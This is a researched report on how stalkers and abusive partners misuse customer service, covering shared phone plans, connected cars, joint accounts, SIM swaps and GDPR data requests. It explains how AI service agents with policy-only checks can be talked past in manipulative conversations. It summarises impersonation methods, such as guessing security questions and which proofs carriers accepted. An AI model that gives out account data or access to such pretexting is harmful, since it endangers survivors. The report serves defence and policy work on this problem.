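# How stalkers and abusive partners exploit customer service, and what AI agents change

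## Stalking, shared accounts and automated customer service

Phone companies, banks, energy suppliers, shops and online platforms keep records of where their customers live, whom they call and sometimes where they are now. Stalkers and abusive partners want those records and control of the accounts. They can get both without hacking, because customer service exists to let people into accounts and answer questions about them. Staff on the phone or behind a counter used to handle these requests. Companies now pass many of them to AI service agents, which are language models that talk to customers and can look up or change account records through software tools.

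### Abuse, stalking and technology

Intimate partner abuse is abuse by a current or former spouse, partner or date. In *The Roles of Phones and Computers in Threatening and Abusing Women Victims*, Belknap, Chu and DePrince (2012) preferred this term to "domestic violence" because it includes conduct that is not physically violent, such as threats, humiliation and control. That matters here because an abuser can get an address from a company without physical violence. Official definitions differ. US health statisticians count physical and sexual violence, stalking and psychological aggression by a partner. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which applies in England and Wales, adds economic abuse and covers relatives as well as partners. "Survivor" usually means anyone who has experienced such abuse or stalking, including people who still live with the abuser.

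Stalking is harder to define, because definitions differ on whose reaction counts. *Stalking*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines it as a pattern of unwanted harassing or threatening tactics that make the victim afraid or concerned for safety. The Office for National Statistics (2024), which runs the main crime survey in England and Wales, requires two or more incidents that cause distress, fear or alarm. Both definitions depend on the survivor noticing something, but an abuser who quietly obtains her new address may cause no fear until he turns up. According to the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026), stalking is harder to prosecute under current law when the victim shows no fear or does not know about it. The British government plans to replace the two existing offences with a single one focused on the stalker's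 behaviour, but has set no date for the legislation.

Belknap and colleagues point out that current partners also stalk, using the same tactics as former ones. Tracking a partner's movements is central to how many abusers maintain control.

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts, apps or connected devices to monitor, threaten, impersonate, harass or otherwise harm someone. *Cyberstalking Perpetrators and Their Methods* (Weekes et al., 2025) reviewed 80 articles on online stalking and found that the most commonly reported method was repeated contact by email, social media or text. Less commonly reported methods included entering the victim's accounts, tracking her location by GPS and posing as her online. A company's help is most useful to a stalker for these less common methods.

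### How common it is, and what the surveys miss

The newest figures come from England and Wales, where the Office for National Statistics estimated on 25 November 2026 that 9.6% of people aged 16 and over, about 4.7 million, had experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2026. Most of them reported abuse by a partner or ex-partner (7.9% of all people). 6.9% reported abuse by someone who was an ex-partner at the time of the interview, though some of that abuse happened while the couple were still together. The overall figure was 7.8% a year earlier. The statisticians think the rise is partly real, but they also changed the questionnaire, and they say one year's data cannot show whether the higher level will last. The Home Office puts the number of people stalked by anyone in the same year at 1.9 million, or 3.9%.

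*The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 34.0% of women and 17.0% of men in the United States have at some point experienced sexual violence, physical violence or stalking by a partner, including 5.2% of women and 2.3% of men in the 12 months before the survey. A partner or ex-partner has stalked 12.2% of women and 4.2% of men. When all kinds of stalkers are counted, 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men have been stalked in their lifetime, according to figures from the same survey given in VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025).

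The American survey with the most detail on stalkers' methods, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)*, is older. As of late 2025, the latest data on its page were from 2019. A study by the bureau, included in a report to Congress by the Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women (2022), estimated that 3.4 million people, or 1.3% of residents aged 16 and over, were stalked that year. About 80% of the victims had a stalker who used technology, 67% knew the stalker, and 29% told the police.

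The Bureau found that 1.8% of women had a stalker of any kind in a year, yet Zhang Kudon and colleagues found a higher figure, 2.4%, just for stalking by a partner or ex-partner. Different years, questions and sampling could all contribute to this mismatch between the two American surveys, and it is a good reason to treat every number here as rough.

Household surveys probably undercount the people for whom a leaked address is most dangerous, because someone who has just fled an abuser may well have no settled home. The survey behind the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) leaves out residents of care homes, student halls and prisons. The American survey leaves out people in institutions and people without housing, and only 16.5% of those sampled responded.

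For this subject, the survey's questions are a bigger problem than its sample. The Bureau asked about twelve kinds of stalking behaviour, including pestering friends or family for information about the victim, which 41.5% of victims of offline stalking reported, but it did not ask about getting information from a company. The nearest items are spying by means of technology (22.3% of victims of stalking with technology) and tracking with a device or app (14.4%), and neither shows how the stalker got access. VAWnet reports that 28.2% of American women have experienced technology-facilitated sexual violence, but that figure does not measure misuse of accounts either. British police leaders write in NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026) that technology now features in almost every area of threat they assess, and that many victims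 never report. The surveys therefore establish that millions of people have an abuser or stalker and that most stalkers use technology. They do not estimate how often an abuser or stalker gets an address or an account from customer service, and a survivor may never find out that it happened.

### An attacker with valid access

Designers of account security mostly plan for attackers who are strangers. Knowledge-based verification asks callers for personal facts, such as a date of birth or a past address, and works to the extent that an attacker doesn't know them. Companies also send one-time codes to a phone or email address, which protect the account if the attacker can't see that phone or inbox. An abusive partner may have known the personal facts for years. He may have bought the victim's phone, and the account may be in his name. If he still can't get in, he can stand over her until she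 reads out the code.

The main evidence on how this happens comes from *A Stalker's Paradise*, a 2018 study in New York City by Freed, Palmer and colleagues. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers. They met the participants through the city's Family Justice Centers, which bring services for survivors together. They then coded about 1,000 pages of transcripts for the ways abusers had used technology.

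Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the survivor's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a shared family plan that sent the bills and call history to him. One survivor said her phone company refused to take her husband's name off her number "because it's in his name." In at least ten cases, the abuser had given a phone to a child, which let him keep watching the household after the survivor had left. She might have no legal right to remove the phone.

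When the abuser did not own the account, he usually got in by ordinary means. Twenty-eight participants described survivors who had shared passwords as proof of trust while the relationship was good. Later, the abuser might demand passwords under threat of violence or eviction. Twenty-six reported that abusers had "hacked" an account, which tended to mean guessing the password or answering the security questions correctly. Some abusers then used the security features against the survivor. A case manager described an account that the survivor could not recover because the codes went to a phone number the abuser controlled. At least seven survivors said the abuser also got into any new accounts they opened.

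Freed and colleagues named this attacker the "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface). He is a hostile but authenticated user who has the same privileges as the rightful user and works through the ordinary screens and menus, without needing to exploit a software flaw. A security team looking for intruders would see a normal login. The study was about devices and online accounts, but the idea extends easily to call centres and chat windows, which are also ordinary interfaces to the same records.

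The figures count participants who raised a topic, and the professionals among them were describing their clients, so 27 out of 89 is not a rate among survivors. Every survivor in the study was a woman, all but one no longer lived with the abuser, and all of them had reached a support service. The study largely leaves out people whom an abuser still watches closely, who are the ones he can most easily force to cooperate. It does provide good evidence of the range of methods and how little skill most of them take.

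The paper also suggested looking for behaviour that distinguishes an abuser from the rightful user even when both have the password, and letting support professionals switch this extra monitoring on. Another suggestion was a safety review before launch, in which an engineer takes the abuser's point of view and looks for features he could use. The paper pointed to a risk in simply shutting the abuser out, because he may become more violent when he loses access.

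An abuser may also have help. Belknap and colleagues cite a small interview study by the criminologist Heather Melton in which over half the women described "proxy stalkers", usually the abuser's friends or relatives, who followed or phoned them at his request. A company that can recognise the abuser may still not recognise other people who call on his behalf.

### What the company checks, and what the AI agent does

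A company makes two separate decisions before giving a caller access to a customer's data. Authentication is checking that a person is who they say they are. Authorisation is deciding what that person, once authenticated, may see or do.

A couple may have two phone lines on one contract in the man's name. He is the account holder, the person who has the contract with the company and can manage every line on it. The woman is an end user, who has a phone but no contract. If he calls, proves who he is and asks for the call records of her line, authentication works as intended. He gets the records if the company's authorisation rule lets the account holder see everything on the account. Now suppose that she has left and opened her own account, and he calls claiming to be her. The authorisation rule is sound, because she may see her own records, so whether he gets them depends on whether the company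 can tell that he is not her. A stricter identity check might stop this second call, but it would not stop the first, because he gave his real identity.

An AI service agent consists of a language model, a written policy and a set of tools. The model takes in the customer's messages and produces the replies. The policy is the company's instructions on what to ask, what to refuse and when to bring in a human. The tools are small programs that read or change records, for example by looking up an order, changing an email address or sending a reset code. When a customer asks for something, the model can answer in words or call a tool and use the result in its next reply. A company can therefore put a safeguard in the policy or in a tool. If the policy tells the model to verify the customer before changing an email address, the safeguard depends on the model following that instruction throughout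 a long and possibly manipulative conversation. A check built into the tool makes the change fail without a valid code, whatever the customer has typed. The choice matters a good deal for account access, the kind of request at issue in the Instagram account takeovers of 2026.

Even a perfectly enforced code goes to whoever has the phone, though. The conversation itself can also put a survivor at risk. The National Network to End Domestic Violence's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* warns that most AI tools store what people tell them and sometimes share it. If a survivor tells a service agent why she needs her number moved, and the abuser can open the account where the transcript is stored, he can read her plan to leave.

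### Three positions an abuser can take

An abuser who goes to a company for help does so from one of three positions, and each defeats a different safeguard.

An abusive partner may be the account holder, in which case he does not need to lie to customer service. If the company gives him the survivor's location or cuts off her phone, the failure is in what it authorises him to do, so better identity checks do not help. Changing what each person controls does help. For instance, line separation moves the survivor's line off the shared account and lets her keep her number.

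The abuser may pose as the survivor. This is a form of pretexting, which means obtaining information by pretending to be someone entitled to it. It works when the company verifies identity with something a partner knows or has. Coercion is a related case, though it fits the category less well. A survivor who makes the call herself with the abuser beside her is who she says she is and has the right code, so she passes every check while asking for what he wants.

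A stalker or abusive partner may also pose as an authority, such as a police officer, instead of as the customer. He can do this by faking an emergency disclosure request, which police use to ask a company for customer data without a court order when someone's life is at risk. Staff have to judge quickly whether the request really comes from the police, and no fact about the customer will help them.

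The New York study has plenty of material on the first two positions, but its list of attacks has no entry for the third. This could mean such attacks are rare, or only that survivors seldom learn how they were found.

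## When the abuser is the account holder

An abuser who holds the account doesn't need to deceive anyone, so the survivor's safety depends on what the company lets an account holder see and do. Account holders can see and do a great deal with phone plans and connected cars.

### What the holder of a phone plan can do

An abusive account holder can monitor his partner's calls and texts and track her phone, according to the National Domestic Violence Hotline's *How to Get Off Your Abusive Partner's Wireless Plan*. The company's records usually show him numbers and times, not what a message said, but that is enough to reveal that she has been calling a shelter or a divorce lawyer. The privacy group EPIC and several survivor organisations backed a US proposal to leave calls to hotlines and shelters off the logs that customers can see (*In the Matter of Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual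 Violence*, 2023). Under it, calls to a sister or a new landlord would still appear.

Phone companies also sell family location features, mainly to parents who want to find a child's phone. On a shared plan, such a feature can also show the account holder where his partner's phone is.

An abuser who holds the account can normally have the survivor's line suspended or cancelled, because he is the company's customer. She then loses the number she uses for work, family and the police, and she stops receiving one-time codes for her other accounts. He can also keep her from moving the number to another company by withholding the account details that a transfer normally requires. She can get a new phone and number, but people who have only the old number can't reach her. In the US, the Safe Connections Act of 2022 requires mobile companies to separate her line from his if she requests it.

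### Connected cars

A connected car has its own mobile data link, and the maker's app lets the owner find the car or control parts of it from anywhere. The owner sets up the app and can then give a few other drivers access, according to a New York Times story filed as testimony with the Oregon Legislature. A couple's car therefore works much like a shared phone plan, with one person controlling everyone's access. According to the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024), abusive partners had used these apps to follow cars in real time, look up past journeys, lock doors, switch off charging and record video and sound. Some survivors did not know that the car was connected.

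The best-documented dispute with a carmaker is a San Francisco case reported in Reuters' *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* (2023). From 2018 onwards, a woman repeatedly asked Tesla to disable her husband's account and give her the data logs. When the couple bought the car, he had made himself the account's administrator and listed her as an additional driver, so she could not remove him without his password. After they separated, she said, she kept finding the car's doors open, its suspension changed or its charging turned off. A family court judge found that he had repeatedly been physically violent towards her, and she had a restraining order against him. Tesla told her it could not remove him because his name was on the title as co-owner.

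In 2020 a police officer asked Tesla for records of remote access to the car. A service manager replied that such logs were available only within seven days of the events, and the investigation stalled. The logs were probably the best evidence of whether the woman's husband had used the technology to stalk her, which he denied. She sued Tesla for negligence and lost. Reuters reported that the company argued she had no proof he had used the technology that way.

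Tesla also argued that making it monitor every owner's app for misuse would be "illogical and impractical" (quoted in Malwarebytes' *Why car location tracking needs an overhaul*, 2024). But she had asked Tesla to disable one named account, not to monitor every owner. Another woman with similar allegations about her ex-husband and a Tesla could cut the car's internet connection herself because she was the primary account owner.

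Mercedes-Benz gave a different reason for a similar refusal. Carscoops reported that a woman had left her husband and driven away in a car whose loan was in his name because he had the better credit rating, although she made all the payments. Mercedes said it could not remove him from the app, even though she had a restraining order. A detective on the case contacted the company more than a dozen times without success.

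These are only the cases that reached a court or a reporter. Reuters could not establish how common such abuse is, and nobody else seems to have a good estimate, but new cases keep appearing. A Sydney man was convicted of 30 domestic violence offences after using his access to a former partner's Tesla app to change her car's settings and harass her, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (2026). A month later, Tech Times UK's *Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her and Control Car* (2026) described a woman whose dealership told her to buy a new car. In November, researchers at the University of New South Wales urged carmakers to deal with the problem, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026).

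Many people who have just left home can't realistically buy another car. Keeping the old one can keep a survivor out of a shelter, because some shelters worry about who is tracking it. The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024) mentions a shelter policy against survivors parking there. One interviewee had repeatedly heard of survivors who had to choose between transport and safety because their restraining orders gave them use of a car that the abuser could still track.

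Some makers have found ways to avoid the ownership question. General Motors told Reuters that its OnStar system lets any driver hide the car's location, even a driver who is not the owner or main user. Rivian was working on something similar in 2023. The industry had also recognised the danger when it suited its case. In 2021 its main US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, cited spousal violence as a reason why California should not make carmakers hand location data to owners who asked for it. (Tesla was not a member.)

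### The state laws that followed

New York and California now require carmakers to cut off another person's remote access to a vehicle within two business days of a valid request. The New York law took effect on 15 May 2025 and California's request process on 1 July, according to a comparison by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity*. Connecticut also passed a law in 2025 providing a request process for survivors (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2025).

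California law requires the applicant to provide the vehicle's identification number and proof of legal possession, which can be the title or a court order awarding her the car. She does not have to prove abuse, and the carmaker may not require the account holder's approval. A court order awarding the car to one person takes priority over a title in both names. Once the carmaker has ended the other person's access, it may not give him any data generated afterwards.

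New York's list of acceptable proof is wider. Under the New York State Senate's *Connected vehicle service; domestic violence victims* (2025), a driver can show that she was married to the car's owner when he bought or leased it. She must also state in writing that she is a victim of domestic violence, but she doesn't need a police report to support this. A carmaker that breaks the law faces a penalty of at most $500 per violation, which is not much of a deterrent for a large company.

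The woman in the Tesla case could probably have used either law, because her name was on the title. The woman in the Mercedes case had a weaker legal claim. If the title was in her husband's name too, she would have needed a court order awarding her the car in California, but in New York her marriage certificate might have been enough.

California's 2024 law also required a control inside the car that would let the driver switch off location access immediately, without a password or proof. Only someone inside the car could switch it back on, and the account holder would get no alert. This is much better suited to an emergency than a web form and a two-day wait, but carmakers said they could not build it in time. On 30 June 2026, the day before the deadline for many existing cars, the governor signed a bill that postponed the requirement. Under the new text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026),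 cars of model year 2027 or older must have the control by 1 July 2027, and cars of model years 2028 to 2030 must have it as soon as practicable after sale. Both groups are exempt where the change is technologically infeasible, but cars from model year 2031 onward are not.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 719* (2026) presented the bill as a delay that preserved the important protections. That is mostly right, since the two-day request process stayed in force, but the bill also weakened a warning to drivers. The 2024 law would have required the car to indicate when someone outside it had accessed its location or controls. Starting with model year 2031, the car only has to indicate that location access is enabled, so the driver can't tell from the warning whether anyone has used it.

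The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk Without Immediate Action* (2026) defended the delay on engineering grounds and reported that the Alliance's members were already running the online request process. The Alliance complained of late opposition from the Consumer Federation of California, which had co-sponsored the 2024 law.

A federal version now before Congress, the Safe Vehicle Access for Survivors Act, would set the same two-day limit nationwide and bar fees (Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell, *Safe Vehicle Access for Survivors Act* summary). In May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put it into a larger motor vehicle bill, which members approved 48 to 1 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026; Fleet Maintenance, *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*, 2026). The plan was to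 fold that bill into a larger one on transport funding.

### When the survivor holds the account

Being the account holder does not always protect a survivor. An abuser can pressure her into naming him as an authorised representative, a person the company may deal with on her behalf. He can then call in his own name and ask about her account, while she remains responsible for the bill. Staff will see on the record that she consented, but not that he pressured her into it.

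*Paying the Price* (Bellini, 2023) provides the closest research evidence. It draws on case notes on 158 survivors who had sought help from a technology clinic in New York City, and on interviews with 16 professionals who advise on money. In what Bellini calls extreme cases, abusers used their authority as owners or authorised users of survivors' accounts to run up debt or use up a service allowance. An authorised user may spend on an account, while a representative may speak for its holder. A survivor may have given permission for either role under threat, but the study does not show how often representatives were appointed that way.

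A company could let an account holder withdraw her partner's permission to deal with the account at any time, but that alone would not solve the problem. If he still lives with her, she may not dare to, and he will notice when the company stops talking to him. It would help if staff checked privately with her from time to time. Australia requires phone companies to review authorised representatives.

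### Joint bank accounts

Banks have a similar difficulty with joint accounts, because both holders are entitled to see and spend the money. *Shortchanged* (Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a study Bellini also worked on, looked for such cases in 2.76 million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. About 974,000 of these included the customer's own description of what had happened. The researchers searched for words for a partner near words for financial abuse and checked the matches by hand. They then used language models to group similar complaints, and read more of those in the groups where known cases clustered. They found 513 relevant complaints, or 464 after removing duplicates and resubmissions.

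The most common complaint, with 186 cases, was that a partner had opened an account in the complainant's name. In another 141 complaints, the partner had failed to meet a financial duty such as child support. Some abusers who shared an account with their partner had given the bank their own phone number for both holders, so that only they received alerts. One complainant's divorce agreement made her ex-husband responsible for their joint account and its debt, but the bank would not remove her name from the account.

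Past consent also counted against complainants. A payment company refused to treat a $10,000 transfer as fraud because the complainant and her ex-boyfriend had paid each other before, although she said he had stolen her phone to make it. Staff sometimes wanted to do more than the rules allowed. A bank teller said she believed one woman but would lose her job if she helped her. Other staff advised complainants to take the matter up with the abuser, which could be dangerous.

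Four of the five authors worked at JPMorgan Chase, so the study is unlikely to be biased against banks. But it records only the complainants' side. The researchers could not verify the complaints, and they warn against reading the counts as proportions. Only one of the 464 complainants used the words "financial abuse", so a bank that waits for customers to use that term will miss nearly all of them.

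### Two people, each asking to exclude the other

Suppose a couple who jointly own a car separate, and each asks the manufacturer to cut off the other's access. Both give their real names, both can produce the title, and each says the other is abusive. Freed and colleagues suggested looking for behaviour that distinguishes an abuser from the rightful user, but here the company's records show two rightful users.

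One answer is to follow the contract or title, which staff can check without deciding who is telling the truth. The judge in the Tesla case, Curtis Karnow, took roughly this view. He wrote in 2022 that both spouses "had a right" to use the technology, and that it was unclear how Tesla could tell whether the woman's allegations were legitimate. A "jilted partner" might invent them out of spite. Following the contract also protects survivors who hold the account, like the Tesla owner who could disconnect her own car.

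A contract often reflects who had power in the relationship when the couple signed it. The Mercedes loan was in the husband's name because of his credit rating, and the Tesla husband ran the account because he had set it up. Abusers who control the household's money will tend to be the account holders. Karnow's worry about invented claims is also weaker when a court has already heard the evidence. In the Tesla case, the family judge had found the wife credible and the husband less so. Tesla replied that the restraining order had not instructed the company to do anything. That was a fair legal point, which California's rule on court orders now partly addresses.

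The other answer is to side with the person who uses the phone or drives the car, since the location data is about her. A mistake could also do her more harm, because wrongly leaving her exposed may put her in physical danger, while a man wrongly cut off from an app still owns his car. California's law spells out that he keeps ownership. For phone plans, EPIC and its allies argued that regulators should put survivors' access ahead of fraud prevention until evidence of fraud appeared. They also wanted survivors to qualify regardless of who held the account. Jane Stoever, whose legal clinic co-sponsored California's 2024 law, called safe access to a vehicle "a lifeline" in the Consumer Federation of California's *CFC Co-Sponsored Bill Protecting Domestic Violence Survivors From Tracking in Their Cars*.

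But the abuser may be the driver. If he has taken a car she owns, a rule that favours the driver lets him shut her out of it. EPIC's point about fraud is also weaker here. Much of it concerned subsidised phone service, where a false claim mainly costs public money, whereas a false claim about a car could hurt another survivor. If both people drive the car, "the user" could mean either of them.

The new laws do not settle the example either. In California, either person on a joint title seems able to have the other cut off without mentioning abuse. If both apply, the carmaker apparently has to disconnect both, unless a court has awarded the car to one of them. In New York, each would have to state that they were a victim, which an abuser could do falsely. The law there does not rank a court order above other kinds of proof.

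A better approach is to judge each request by what it would do to the other person. A request not to be tracked takes little away from the other person, so the company can grant it to both without working out who is lying. General Motors' option to hide the car's location works this way, as would California's in-car control. A co-owner loses a way of finding a stolen car, but that seems small next to the risk of leading a stalker to a shelter. A request to take away someone's phone line or use of the car is much more serious, and it is reasonable to require a court order or a specific legal process first.

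California's in-car control stops tracking but not remote commands, so a survivor still has to apply to the carmaker to stop her ex-husband from locking the doors or turning off the charging. A joint bank account is harder to deal with because each holder has a legitimate reason to see what the other spends. A survivor can keep new spending private by opening her own account, but she may stay liable for the joint debts until the bank agrees to release her.

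## When the abuser poses as the victim

When a survivor opens her own phone or bank account, the abuser no longer has the rights of an account holder. To get into the new account through customer service, he has to convince the company that he is her. Staff who have never met her can only compare the caller's answers with the company's records, and he may know those answers as well as she does.

### Facts a partner already knows

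Companies have long used knowledge-based verification, such as asking for the name of a first school, to let in customers who have forgotten a password. Reeder and Schechter (2011) listed the ways these security questions fail, including when the attacker is a partner or relative who already knows the answer. A case manager told Freed and colleagues that survivors had not necessarily kept such facts private while the relationship was good. A survivor can change her password on the day she leaves, but not her date of birth or her mother's maiden name.

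Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It’s no secret*, tested the personal questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, then the four most popular webmail providers, used for resetting passwords. Participants answered the questions, and their acquaintances then tried to guess the answers. The study involved 130 people, according to press coverage quoted in Memex's *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?* Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17% of the answers. Those they did trust guessed 28% of the answers to the questions for Microsoft's Hotmail, the trade magazine CIO reported in *Study*.

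Participants forgot 20% of their own answers to security questions within six months. Anything a company does to help a forgetful customer, such as allowing more attempts or giving a hint, also helps an ex-partner who is posing as her.

For an abusive ex-partner, 28% is probably too low. The trusted group may have included friends as well as spouses, and some questions asked about favourites, such as a town or sports team, which even a spouse can get wrong. If a company asks for a date of birth and a previous address, a spouse almost certainly knows both.

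Many websites at the time accepted one correct answer as proof of identity. Reeder and Schechter later concluded from the results that none of the questions was good enough to identify a user on its own. Yahoo had replaced all nine of its questions by the time the study came out. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues analysed real answers from Google's users and found security questions far less secure than passwords, partly because people who invented false answers tended to invent the same ones. This helps strangers who try common answers, but a false answer might still help against an ex-partner who knows the true one.

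### Moving her number to another SIM card

A phone number works on whichever SIM card the phone company has linked to it. A customer with a new card asks the company to change the link. In a SIM swap attack, someone else makes that request and receives the customer's calls and texts on his own phone.

In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested how easily an attacker could get US carriers to move a victim's phone number to a new SIM card. The Princeton team opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five carriers, and used each phone for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and requested the swap for each number. They played an attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten.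 The carriers moved 39 of the 50 numbers.

| Carrier | Numbers moved, out of 10 | What the carrier accepted as proof |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8 calls), recently dialled numbers (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No correct answer in any of the 6 |
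| US Mobile | 3 | No correct answer in any of the 3 |

The researchers showed that an outsider can influence a customer's seemingly private payment and call histories without passing any identity check, and so can know the answers to questions about them in advance. Four of the carriers always asked first for a PIN or password, which is a stronger check. This didn't help, because a caller who failed it could move on to easier questions and needed only one correct answer, however many they had already got wrong.

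In the nine successful calls to Tracfone and US Mobile, staff moved the number even though the caller had never given a correct answer. Some forgot to ask. The companies' software evidently let staff change the SIM card without verifying the caller, so only their instructions required the check. An AI service agent has the same weakness if its instructions require an identity check but its tools don't enforce it.

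Some staff also gave away information while trying to be helpful. In three calls, US Mobile representatives disclosed the full billing address before the caller had passed any check, and in four more they disclosed part of it. A fraudster would use the address to answer the next security question, but it may be all that a stalker wants if his former partner has moved.

The callers in the simulated attacks lacked personal facts, such as a street address or date of birth, that Tracfone and US Mobile accepted as proof of identity. An ex-partner would often know them, so the lower success rates at these two companies should not reassure survivors much. A man's voice might make it harder for him to impersonate a female survivor by phone, but he can have a friend call, clone the survivor's voice with software, or use text chat.

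The results are from 2019 and apply to prepaid phones, which made up about a fifth of US mobile connections. The researchers also tried one contract account at each of three carriers and found signs of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to establish much. Prepaid phones are an obvious choice for someone who has just left an abuser and has little money, since they are cheaper and require no credit check.

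T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call histories to verify customers. An order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2023), which regulates US carriers, requires them to authenticate customers securely before moving a number to a new device or provider, and to notify the customer immediately of any such request. Carriers must also let customers lock their accounts against these changes, according to Nelson Mullins' *CPNI Privacy Cyber Security and TCPA Update*. Locks and alerts suit this threat better than another security question because they don't depend on facts the abuser might know, though an alert does little good if he is reading her messages.

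The requirements have been slow to take effect. The order formally took effect in January 2024, but without several of its main parts. That July, the FCC postponed all compliance until the White House budget office gave its approval, as tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) explains. The office approved on 15 January 2025, but the law firm Nelson Mullins advised afterwards that the rules would apply only once the FCC had published a notice of that approval.

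### What the abuser gains with the number

After a SIM swap, the survivor's phone loses service, and one-time codes for her other accounts go to the abuser's device. To find out what an attacker could do with such codes, Lee and colleagues opened accounts at 145 websites that sent them by text message or phone call. At 17 of the sites, control of the phone number was enough to take over an account. These sites let users set up their accounts so that a texted code could both reset the password and pass the second login check. Thirteen of them recommended this setup or made it the default.

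At 83 sites, more than half of those studied, an attacker who controlled a user's phone number and knew the password could get past the security settings the site recommended or required. The password is a real obstacle for a stranger, but much less of one for a former partner. Seven sites had also signed users up for texted codes without telling them, so a survivor may not know which of her accounts depend on her phone number.

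Her email account is probably the most useful one he could reach, because other companies use email to reset passwords. Reeder and Schechter warned that an attacker who takes over a webmail account may get into the owner's accounts elsewhere. One successful call to a carrier could give him her email, and through it her accounts at companies he has never contacted.

The calls he receives in her place also put her at risk. A shelter, lawyer or police officer who calls her back will reach him, and so will a bank that calls the number on file to check a suspicious request.

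If her phone suddenly goes dead, she at least has a warning that something is wrong. She may have little time to act, since SIM swaps are often instant and usually take no more than two hours. Moving a number to a different carrier can take several days. Lee and colleagues reported the flaw to the 17 websites in January 2020 and published the sites' responses that March.

### Asking for her data under privacy law

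An abuser doesn't need access to a victim's account if the company will send him a copy of the victim's data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask almost any organisation for their personal data, and it normally has a month to reply. The organisation may take "all reasonable measures" to verify who is asking, but the regulation does not specify which. Regulators can impose heavy fines on a company that wrongly refuses a request.

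*GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019) tested whether someone could use this right to obtain another person's data. James Pavur, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, posed as his partner and co-author, Casey Knerr, with her consent. He wrote to about 150 organisations from an email address set up in her name. At first he used only information a stranger could find or guess, such as her name, phone numbers and email addresses. He sent the letters in two batches and used what he learned from the first to make the second more convincing.

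Just over half of the organisations held data about Knerr. About a quarter of those (roughly 20) sent sensitive information without verifying the request. Another 15% asked for proof that the pair considered easy to steal or forge, such as a signed statement. About 40% asked for something Pavur could not provide, most often a message from the email address on file or a login to Knerr's account. Another 3% misread the letter and deleted her account.

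Some organisations lowered their demands when he objected. A large gaming company asked him to log in, but released the data after he claimed to have forgotten the password. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of a passport, then agreed to accept a postmarked envelope. Several others accepted a bank statement with everything except her name and address covered up.

An ex-partner could easily have all of these, since her post may still be arriving at his home. Even the stronger checks look weaker against him. If he knows her email password, he can pass the check that Pavur failed most often.

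The organisations released more than 60 items of data. Pavur and Knerr graded them by their usefulness for further attacks, mainly fraud. The highest group included a US Social Security number and old leaked passwords, some of which still worked, including one for a bank account. They graded several years of rail journeys and a history of hotel stays as medium, and the existence of a dating profile as low. A stalker would rank them differently. The rail journeys could show him where his victim now spends her time, and a jealous ex-partner might become violent on learning of the dating profile.

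The pair called their study preliminary. It had a single target, and they picked the organisations informally, mostly ones that did business in Britain or the United States. They did not forge documents, so an attacker willing to do so would probably have obtained more. The largest companies tended to handle the requests well, while charities and mid-sized organisations accounted for about 70% of the mishandled requests. A survivor may never have heard of some of the organisations that hold her data. The leaked passwords, for example, came from a security firm that Knerr had never dealt with.

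Pavur and Knerr wanted regulators to specify what counts as reasonable proof and to promise not to punish companies that refuse a suspicious request in good faith. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines on these requests. They call for proportionate checks and discourage companies from routinely asking for copies of identity documents. This spares people from sending copies of their passports to shops, but it encourages companies to rely on logins and email accounts, which an abusive partner may control.

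### What is known about real cases

Abusers have posed as their victims in some documented cases, but few of these involve a call to customer service. The most common complaint Bhattacharya and colleagues found was that a partner had opened an account in the survivor's name. In those cases, a lender accepted one person as another, if only on a form. One participant in the New York study told Freed and colleagues that her abuser had contacted her potential employers, pretending to be her, and sabotaged the meetings she had arranged.

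The "hacking" described in that study can also be impersonation. An abuser who resets his victim's password by answering her security questions is posing as her to the company, even if only a web page checks the answers. Freed and colleagues did not count how many cases involved security questions and how many involved guessed passwords.

Advice for survivors mostly deals with other kinds of impersonation. WomensLaw's *What are some ways that an abuser might use technology for impersonation?* warns of fake profiles, emails and caller IDs that abusers use to get information from a survivor's friends, family or employer. It also describes abusers who forge messages to make themselves look like the victim. A company that asks for evidence of abuse could receive such forgeries.

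None of this evidence shows how often abusers pose as their victims. Successful impersonation calls to customer service are especially hard to count, because the company's records will normally show that the customer phoned and passed the identity check. A survivor who complains has to persuade the company that the caller was somebody else.

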